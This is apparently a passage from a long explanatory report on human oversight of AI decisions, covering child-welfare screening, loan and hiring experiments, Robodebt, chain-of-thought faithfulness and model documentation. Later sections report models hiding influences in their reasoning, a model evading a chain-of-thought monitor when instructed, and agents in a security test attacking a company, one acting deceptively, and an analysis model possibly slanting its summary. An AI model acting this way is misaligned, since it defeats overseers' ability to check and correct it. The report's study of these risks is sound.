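A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions closer to a controlled comparison. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. In 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives the screener a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove the child from home.

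Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so it displayed wrong scores on some calls. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners had started to take the scores into account once the county introduced them, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool's recommendation.

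The screeners managed this without an explanation of the score. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the tool gave a score of 19 to a family with no earlier reports, and the caller complained only of an untidy garden, the screener had reason to doubt the score. The county also expected screeners to use their judgement and to treat the score as one consideration among several.

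In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from the one the tool should have displayed. The researchers could not establish whether a particular child was in danger. A screener who partly ignored the scores would also have agreed less often with the wrong ones, even without noticing any fault. Even so, the children benefited from having someone with independent information make the decision.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed the screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how far the screeners relied on the tool, as did the screeners' knowledge of circumstances it could not capture.

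Staff in both Poland and Allegheny could override the software, but the Allegheny screeners appear to have done so more often. One likely reason is that they had independent information. Comparing the two cases cannot isolate the effect of that information, because the jobs also differ in many other ways, including how serious a mistake would be.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased model

In a more controlled study, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The decisions were simulated, so the study cannot show how these people behave at work, but they came from the professions that the AI Act expects to oversee such systems.

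The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to solve as many sums as they could in five minutes. These people also played a game in which they received a small loan, saw the money triple and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict both results. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, either to hire someone good at sums or to lend to someone who would repay well, and earned more for choosing well.

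Of the professionals, 460 chose applicants without AI, 477 had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and 474 had a "fair" model that used neither. Both groups with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs beside each characteristic showing feature attributions computed with LIME. The researchers also told the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the fair-model group that relying on theirs would prevent discrimination.

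| | Average repaid on a loan of 100 | Average sums solved by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Following the generic model every time | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Following the fair model every time | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better with either model than without one, mainly because they hardly followed the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 50. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. The models' advantage may be overstated, however, because the researchers kept no separate data for a final test, as they report in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact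 of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The generic model still influenced who was chosen. Without AI, professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while with the generic model they chose more men, fewer women and fewer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the effect on women inconsistently, in some places as a new bias against them and in another as a smaller bias against men. The shift towards men is therefore clearer than whether women ended up at a disadvantage.

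The researchers also conclude that professionals overrode the fair model partly to follow their own discriminatory preferences. Those preferences, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, affected choices about equally with and without AI. This shows that the fair model did not remove the professionals' preferences, but it is weaker evidence that they overrode it to act on them.

The professionals' opinions of the models are more troubling for anyone who relies on explanations. They rated the generic model as just as fair as the other, even though the researchers had told them it could lead to discrimination and the display showed it marking applicants down for being women or Italian. Those who said they had relied more on their model were no more likely to have followed it.

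Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that the LIME explanations even encouraged a false belief about how the models worked. LIME gives each characteristic a separate weight, whereas the models could combine characteristics in more complicated ways. In later interviews, some professionals assumed that the AI just added up the characteristics, and thought that they were better at seeing how, say, age and income interact. An explanation can therefore give people an unfounded reason to prefer their own judgement.

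The thirteen professionals who gave interviews generally put their employer's interests and instructions ahead of their own view of fairness. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Some wanted explanations partly for reassurance that their own decision was correct, which could make them less inclined to look for errors. With so few volunteers, the interviews can suggest reasons for the results but cannot show how common those reasons are.

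The payments may also have affected how the professionals behaved. Like many employers, the researchers rewarded them for picking people who performed well, in this case by solving more sums or repaying more money, but not for treating men and women equally.

### Robodebt and the pressure to save money

The error in Australia's Robodebt scheme was easy to understand. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income that people on benefits had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the figures did not match, the scheme could treat the annual income as if it had been earned evenly over 26 fortnights and demand money back.

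Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The scheme would have treated her as earning A$500 in every fortnight when she had truthfully declared no income.

Some staff understood that the scheme was producing false debts, but this did not stop it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017, and the scheme continued. The government had already counted on large savings, which shrank with each debt a reviewer cancelled. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Robodebt is only partly a case of failed review, because automation had removed most of the checks that officials used to make before the government demanded repayment.

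### What an explanation could repair

Explanations address lack of understanding more directly than they address other obstacles. A list of points would have shown the Polish advisers which answers produced a profile, but without independent knowledge of the job-seeker, they might still have missed a wrong answer. The recruiters and bankers had such a list for every applicant, and some misread it.

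Reviewers' lack of time is harder to fix. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An explanation for each grade would have given them more to read, so it would have helped only if it made the grade quicker to check.

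A loan officer with 50 files to review in seven working hours also has little time, about eight minutes per file. Even if a note on the screen points to a doubtful debt record, the officer needs time to phone the other lender.

Reviewers who have the formal right to override a system may be afraid to use that right. The EDPS observes that they worry about the consequences, especially if the system later turns out to have been right, and may feel unqualified to challenge it on specialised data. An explanation could help a little by giving the reviewer something to show a manager, such as proof that the model used the wrong debt. But it cannot make the manager listen, so the reviewer may still lack what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

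Explanations help least when reviewers have the wrong incentives. If a bank judges its officers by how many files they close, an explanation gives them no incentive to keep a file open. It may even do harm by giving them a ready-made reason to let a refusal stand.

Removing these pressures would not guarantee good review either. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians chose antidepressants with no sales targets and no managers watching, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. To find out what limits its reviewers, an organisation could vary one condition at a time, for example by giving some officers twice as long per file and others an explanation. The workplace cases above suggest which conditions to vary, but they do not show how much each change would help.

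### Whether human review makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green thinks the problem is too fundamental for better working conditions to solve. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

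Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies ask, and that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would otherwise have to defend a faulty algorithm can reply that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can both blame that person for not catching it.

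Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had sentenced him with the help of a commercial risk score whose workings the company kept secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, provided that they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not treat the scores as decisive. The court relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify using a score that neither the judge nor the defendant could examine.

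Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. The burden of proof would fall on the agency rather than on the official who later reviews individual cases.

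Walter (2023) makes a similar demand in a policy brief on the AI Act for ZEW, a German economic research institute. He wants human oversight to be tested, including whether feedback improves it. He argues that nobody should rely on oversight if testing shows that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. The Polish ministry could have run such a test by including old files with known errors in a training exercise and counting how many errors the advisers corrected. A poor result would have been a reason to change the scheme before it affected anyone.

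One reply to Green is that he is right about individuals, but institutions can make up for their weaknesses. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. His principles include limited terms of office, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre study, also recommends moving from individual reviewers to an integrated system, with training, clear rules for overrides and continuous monitoring of results.

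Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, argues that oversight is also valuable because it makes a person accountable and because a person can respond to individual circumstances with empathy. An applicant may care about being heard even if the officer catches few errors. This only partly answers Green, because a person with eight minutes and no real power to change the outcome can offer little empathy, and Green objects to holding that person accountable.

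If some reviewers resist wrong scores, as the Allegheny study suggests, removing them because others fail would leave some people worse off. Under Green's proposal, an agency could use evidence like Allegheny's to justify keeping them. But approval before launch cannot correct a wrong debt in an individual file, and the evidence behind that approval goes out of date as staff and software change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works.

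Green wrote about government, and his proposal is harder to apply to the bank. Voters can reasonably expect a say in how a labour office treats the unemployed, but no public body approves a private bank's plans for reviewing loans in the way he describes. A regulator would have to require the evidence instead, and Article 14 of the AI Act does not clearly require it.

### What regulators expect of a person in the loop

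In its 2025 paper, the EDPS still recommends that systems give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale for each decision, so that they can judge whether the logic is sound. It also warns that adding a person does not in itself improve decisions and should not serve to deflect accountability.

The experiments in earlier sections give limited support for relying on either recommendation alone. The EDPS also recommends that systems pass unclear cases to a person. Its example is a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what a claimant has declared, the same kind of conflict that led to demands for money under Robodebt.

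Financial regulators have begun to doubt whether a person can review every AI decision. Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference that relying on a person to approve everything an AI agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". An AI agent carries out sequences of actions, such as trades or payments, on its own. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

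Breeden is mainly concerned about speed and scale. Suppose a trading agent places ten orders a second and a reviewer needs five seconds for each. Even with a perfect explanation of every order, the firm would need 50 reviewers working without a break, and the market would have moved before they decided. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank is considering safeguards that could limit or halt trading across the whole market. People would then set the limits in advance and decide when trading may resume. To do that, they would need to understand how agents behave in large numbers rather than why one agent placed an order.

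Most firms do not seem to have reached this point. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. These firms used agents mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out. The figures describe only the firms that took part and do not show how often people disagreed with an agent or whether they were right to.

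## Whether people can check the reasons a language model gives

The lending models in the earlier examples produce a score, and separate software explains it. A large language model can write its own explanation in full sentences. A bank might use one to read an applicant's documents, recommend a refusal and draft the letter that justifies it. The loan officer would then review an argument instead of a list of weights.

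### Reasons written before and after the answer

A feature attribution comes from a fixed calculation, which anyone with access to the scoring model can repeat. A language model generates its stated reason, such as "her debts are too high", in the same way as it generates its recommendation, and nothing guarantees that the reason matches what produced the recommendation.

If the officer asks for reasons after the model has recommended a refusal, the reply cannot have influenced the recommendation. Many newer models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model generates each new piece from everything before it, but other influences may never appear in the text. The officer may also not see the original chain, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead, according to Palod, Biswas and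 Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

People easily mistake a model's supporting arguments for a record of how it worked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

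The reasons a language model gives are usually legible, meaning that a person can follow them, but that does not make them faithful to how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the legibility of a chain of thought from 0 to 4, and separately scores its coverage, which is whether it contains every step a reader needs to reach the same answer. A chain can get full marks for legibility even if it is confused or has no bearing on the final answer, and high scores on both measures would not establish that it is faithful.

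### Influences that the text leaves out

Researchers test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions it. They might ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a remark the second time that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In the bank's case, the remark could be a note on the file that the branch manager expects a refusal.

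Language models often do not mention hints that influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which reasoning models mentioned some types of hint as rarely as 25 per cent of the time. The paper also reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5 per cent of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. A loan officer who reads only the final answer could therefore miss an influence that was disclosed in the chain of thought.

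The percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the chains. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated classifier rated 69.7 per cent of the chains faithful and another 82.6 per cent. Both ranked the models in the same order, so the test is better for comparing models than for establishing how often any one of them is faithful. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that invited them to break a rule. All these tests cover only influences that researchers thought to plant.

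Developers also read a model's chain of thought to detect misconduct, and they call the model monitorable if this works. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over the content of its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

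OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The results show that a more capable and better-behaved model can be harder to check by reading its chain of thought, but they don't establish that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

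### Tracing the computation inside the model

In March 2025, Anthropic published one method for tracing how a language model reaches an answer, in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of a model, with components that respond to recognisable concepts. For a single prompt, they then graphed which components had activated which others on the way to the answer.

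Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their graph of the computation showed components for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. They checked this by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This check matters because the graph describes a substitute model, which can differ from the original.

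The method can also expose an unfaithful explanation. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model described the standard school method of carrying the one when asked how it had added the numbers.

Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand an attribution graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. The graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. At three hours each, tracing the 50 files that a loan officer reviews in a day would take 150 hours of expert work, and loan files are much longer than those prompts. The method is more realistic for a developer or auditor who already suspects a particular fault and can choose a few short prompts to investigate.

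### Following the steps without understanding them

An officer without such tools has to infer from the text which considerations mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one.

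Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about these chains. Each question marked one sentence and offered four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the one whose removal would change the marked sentence. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

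In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made a difference. Deleting an earlier sentence that had already stated the distance did not, although a reader would naturally choose that sentence.

The example also shows a limit of the test. The original problem gave the distance of 60 metres, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence, which may have been redundant without being irrelevant. Levy and colleagues also did not ask anyone to find a mistake, and people can check a sum without knowing which sentence influenced which. But an officer who wants to know whether a model relied on an applicant's address does need to know what influenced what, and people in this study could barely tell, even though the text was legible.

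Some researchers measure legibility without human readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures length, repetition and changes of direction, and tests whether a weaker model can continue a partial chain of reasoning. These measures may indicate whether one AI can supervise another, but they can't replace a test of what a loan officer understands.

### A true reason that does not help

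A language model can also explain a decision that other software made, in which case anyone who knows the software's rules can check the reasons exactly. Suppose a bank automatically refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income or who have been in their job for less than 12 months. An applicant fails both rules, but the model's letter mentions only her debts. What the letter says is true, but when she pays off a loan and applies again, the bank refuses her because of her job.

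Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often this happens. He converted seven sets of rules into programs, including American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and rules that control access to software. He drew 420 refusals from these programs, and half of the refusals had more than one reason before he fixed what the person was asking for. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of the refusals.

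He counts an explanation as giving recourse if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. Let each reason Rᵢ be a smallest set of facts that is enough to force the refusal, given what the person is asking for. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the person may change. The explanation gives recourse if and only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

An explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. For the loan applicant, the reasons are debt and time in job, so an explanation that cites only debt fails. If two reasons share a fact, citing that fact can be enough for both. In six of the seven sets of rules, however, in at least 95 per cent of refusals with several reasons, no single reason was enough.

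| Models | Explanations of multi-reason refusals that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% |

Each range runs from the weakest to the strongest model in the group. Even the leading commercial models averaged only 84 per cent when a refusal had four or more reasons. For 37 per cent of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused.

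Adding one instruction, to name every rule behind the refusal, raised the rate of giving recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had given it less than 90 per cent of the time. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models also cited more facts irrelevant to the refusal.

An explanation can cite the right facts and still give advice that doesn't work. Arunkumar asked 13 models to address the person directly, extracted the changes they proposed and reran the rules with exactly those changes. The advice worked as written in 8 to 56 per cent of explanations, depending on the model.

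The usual check on an explanation, whether its stated reasons are correct, is poor at detecting whether acting on it would work. In one study, three language models asked to judge correctness gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations one of the two highest ratings. The models also rated pairs in which only one explanation gave the person a way to change the decision. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated that explanation higher in 62 per cent of pairs when asked about correctness, and in 97 per cent when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A bank's compliance staff could likewise ask whether an applicant who acted on the reasons in a rejection letter would then be approved, as well as whether those reasons are true.

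These results come from a single researcher who relied on a language model to extract the cited facts, although his own labels for 200 explanations led to the same verdict on 95 per cent of them. He simplified the rules and drew the cases from all possible combinations of facts, so the percentages don't describe real applicants. The problem is less severe for a credit score, where lower debt can make up for a short time in a job. An applicant can also learn from a letter exactly how to pass next time without finding out that the bank recorded her debts wrongly.

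### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested how people use explanations when deciding whether an answer is wrong, a task nobody in Arunkumar's study did. They had 308 American adults answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

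| What participants saw | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. People rejected wrong answers most often when Theta gave sources without an explanation, but even then they rejected fewer than a third of those answers. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains why so few participants caught the errors.

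The best choice for overall accuracy depends on how accurate the AI is. If Theta were right 90 per cent of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be right in about 74 per cent of cases with explanations and sources, and 69 per cent with sources alone.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but did not open any. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because those who opened sources were already more careful.

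Participants were also better at spotting wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were right 30.3 per cent of the time on these three questions, compared with 16.7 per cent when the wrong explanation was consistent, but about 70 per cent still accepted the wrong answer. The researchers did not vary the contradictions experimentally, so the three questions may also have been easier than the other nine.

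Palod and colleagues used harder questions, whose answers their participants could not easily check. They gave 125 people with a high-school education problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
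| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers, and that only two-sided arguments help. The table gives weak support for the claim about chains of thought, because people who saw them accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided arguments.

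The group shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between this group and the one without explanations could easily be due to chance. The idea deserves a larger test, because an officer who reads the best case against a refusal at least has something to check.

People's own opinion of an explanation was again a poor guide to its value. Participants called the one-sided arguments helpful 83 per cent of the time, but the chains of thought only 56.5 per cent. When they found a chain helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 66.7 per cent judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of 50 people that planted errors in some chains, likewise found that people's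 preference for a format did not reliably match how well they checked the reasoning or judged when to trust it.

Agreeing with a model's answer may also make people less critical of its reasons. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that participants who agreed with a model's answer detected fewer errors in its reasoning. This is a correlation, and missing an error could also lead someone to agree. Still, a loan officer who expects a refusal should probably not be the only person to check the model's reasons for it.

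### More records than anyone can read

All these readers had a single answer to read, but AI agents can leave far more text than a reviewer can read. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI over six days.

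About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read everything once. This estimate is low because about 6,000 items were files and many messages made little sense without their context.

The reviewers also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including their raw chains of thought. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of that length would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

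The reviewers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the records, often by directing other agents, and selected passages for people to inspect. Their reports alone came to well over 1,000 pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR says it checked samples by hand where it could, but had to defer substantially to the agents.

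This gave the reviewers a second AI system to oversee. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The reviewers took some time to notice these mistakes and expect that others remain.

Some errors affected how the summaries portrayed the agents' conduct. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the reviewers had another analysis agent look at the same conduct, it suggested that the first account might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, which was even further from the reviewers' own reading.

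GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately given a misleading picture. A different model might have had less reason to favour the agents under review, though it could still have missed data or invented findings.

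METR thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but it is less confident in the result than in its findings on simpler incidents that people can examine by hand. METR discloses this lower confidence in its report, but someone who read only a polished summary would not know about it.

Reviewers can measure some of the risk by reading a random sample of the original records and comparing it with the AI's classifications. If they check 300 of 70,000 items and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong. Checking them takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. But 1 per cent of 70,000 is 700 items, and the most important evidence may be rare. If only ten messages reveal who planned an attack, a random sample of 300 has about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. The reviewers would have to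 rely on the AI's search to find those messages, and the sample would give them little evidence of whether it had.

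## What documentation records, who can use it and what it costs

A loan officer sees one application at a time and can't tell from the screen how often the model is wrong about similar people. The model's developer can measure this error rate before selling the model and record it. The applicant benefits only if that record reaches someone at the bank with the time to read it and the authority to act on it.

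### The main documents and their readers

Two of the best-known forms of documentation came from AI researchers rather than lawmakers. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why the data were collected, whom they cover, how they were labelled and which uses are unsuitable. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar short document for trained models. A model card describes a model's intended uses and limits, and reports its accuracy separately for different groups, such as older and younger women.

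| Document | Author | Main readers | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whoever assembled the data | Developers who may train a model on the data | Origin, coverage and gaps of the data |
| Model card | The model's developer | People who may use the model or build on it | Intended uses, limits, accuracy by group |
| Technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | Design, data, tests, risks, accuracy by group |
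| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers, such as the bank | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, how to oversee the system |
| Model documentation form | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities and companies that build on the model | Architecture, training data, permitted uses, energy use |
| System card | Developer of a large model | The public | Capabilities, safety tests, observed misbehaviour |

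Annex IV of the AI Act sets out the contents of the technical documentation under nine headings. These include the system's design, training data, test results, risk management and later changes. The provider must also state how accurate the system is for the particular groups it is meant for. The provider keeps the file for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. The bank receives the instructions for use but has no general right to see the file.

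General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU's code of practice for their developers, published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form. For each item, the form indicates whether the information is for the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. If a software company builds a credit product on such a model and sells it to a bank, the bank is two steps away from the people who trained the model.

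Anyone can read a system card, but the cards are long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages long in May 2025. System cards also describe the model as its developer tested it, so a bank that adds its own instructions and data may see different behaviour.

### One error rate on its way to the screen

Suppose a developer tests a credit-scoring model on 10,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have refused 600 of them, or 6 per cent. Among the 200 who had recently returned from parental leave, it would have refused 30, or 15 per cent. A loan officer who knew this could check refusals of such applicants more carefully, but the figure can be lost at several points before it reaches the officer.

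The developer may never calculate the error rate for this group. If the training data record parental leave as unemployment, nobody can identify the 200 people and count the errors. The problem is not visible in the overall error rate either, which would still be 5.8 per cent without this group. Even a developer who finds the difference may think it too uncertain to report, because with only 200 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 20 per cent.

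Even if the provider records the figure in the technical documentation, the bank may not see it. The AI Act requires the instructions for use to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves the provider some discretion. A provider might write only that performance may vary for applicants with irregular employment. That would be true, but the bank still wouldn't know which applicants to look at or how much worse the model does for them.

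The bank can also make a correct figure out of date. If the developer tested the model with a limit of 9 per cent default risk and the bank sets its limit at 7 per cent, the bank will refuse more good borrowers in every group than the instructions indicate. The figure can also go out of date when the supplier retrains the model but the bank keeps the old instructions. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a proposal for organising AI compliance in Canada, offers buyers contract terms for this problem. Suppliers would hand over their bias-testing methods and results, and give 30 days' notice of updates that affect the decision logic.

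Finally, the instructions probably end up with the bank's compliance staff, while the officer's screen has room only for a score and a limit. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring gets worse when relevant information is hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Here, the error rate is in a manual and the parental leave is recorded in the application file, with no link between the two.

The figure means that the model refuses 15 per cent of good borrowers in this group. Even if it reached the officer, the officer could misread it as the share of the group's refusals that are wrong. That share depends on how many people in the group default, and it could be much higher or lower. A useful note on the screen would leave out the percentage and ask the officer to check whether the employment gap was parental leave.

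### What developers leave out

When developers can choose what to document, they often leave out the parts that matter most for oversight. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. About 74 per cent had a section on training, but only about 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent had one on evaluation, so readers could rarely find out how well a model worked.

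These percentages probably make documentation look worse than it is for products that banks buy, since anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and many uploads are experiments. But the researchers checked only whether a section was present, not whether it was correct or useful, so the percentages could also overstate the quality of the documentation. They also added detailed cards to 42 popular models and found a moderate association with more downloads. This suggests that people choosing a model value documentation, although downloads don't measure whether they used the model more carefully.

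Large companies do not always disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores major developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM received 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. The 2025 edition added criteria and companies, so the fall does not mean that the same companies published a third less. IBM's score does show that a company can meet almost all the criteria and stay in business.

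The index scores developers on what they disclose, not on whether anyone learns from it, so a developer could score well with documents that no loan officer would understand.

### What writers and readers find difficult

Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) watched 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer questions from datasheets about their own data. The participants had trouble guessing what an outsider would need to know. They also did not connect the questions with the harm a dataset might cause, even though the questions were partly meant to prevent such harm. They wanted forms that fitted their work and were filled in automatically where possible. Automation could copy the size of a dataset into a form, but someone would have to notice that "unemployed" includes people on parental leave before the form could include this.

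Readers can also find documentation hard to use. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Anamaria Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people, some of them specialists in machine learning or AI ethics and the others analysts who used models without such training. A bank's compliance staff are more like the analysts. The team had observed that existing model cards mostly suited specialists, so it tried out versions that let readers explore the results and test the model on their own examples.

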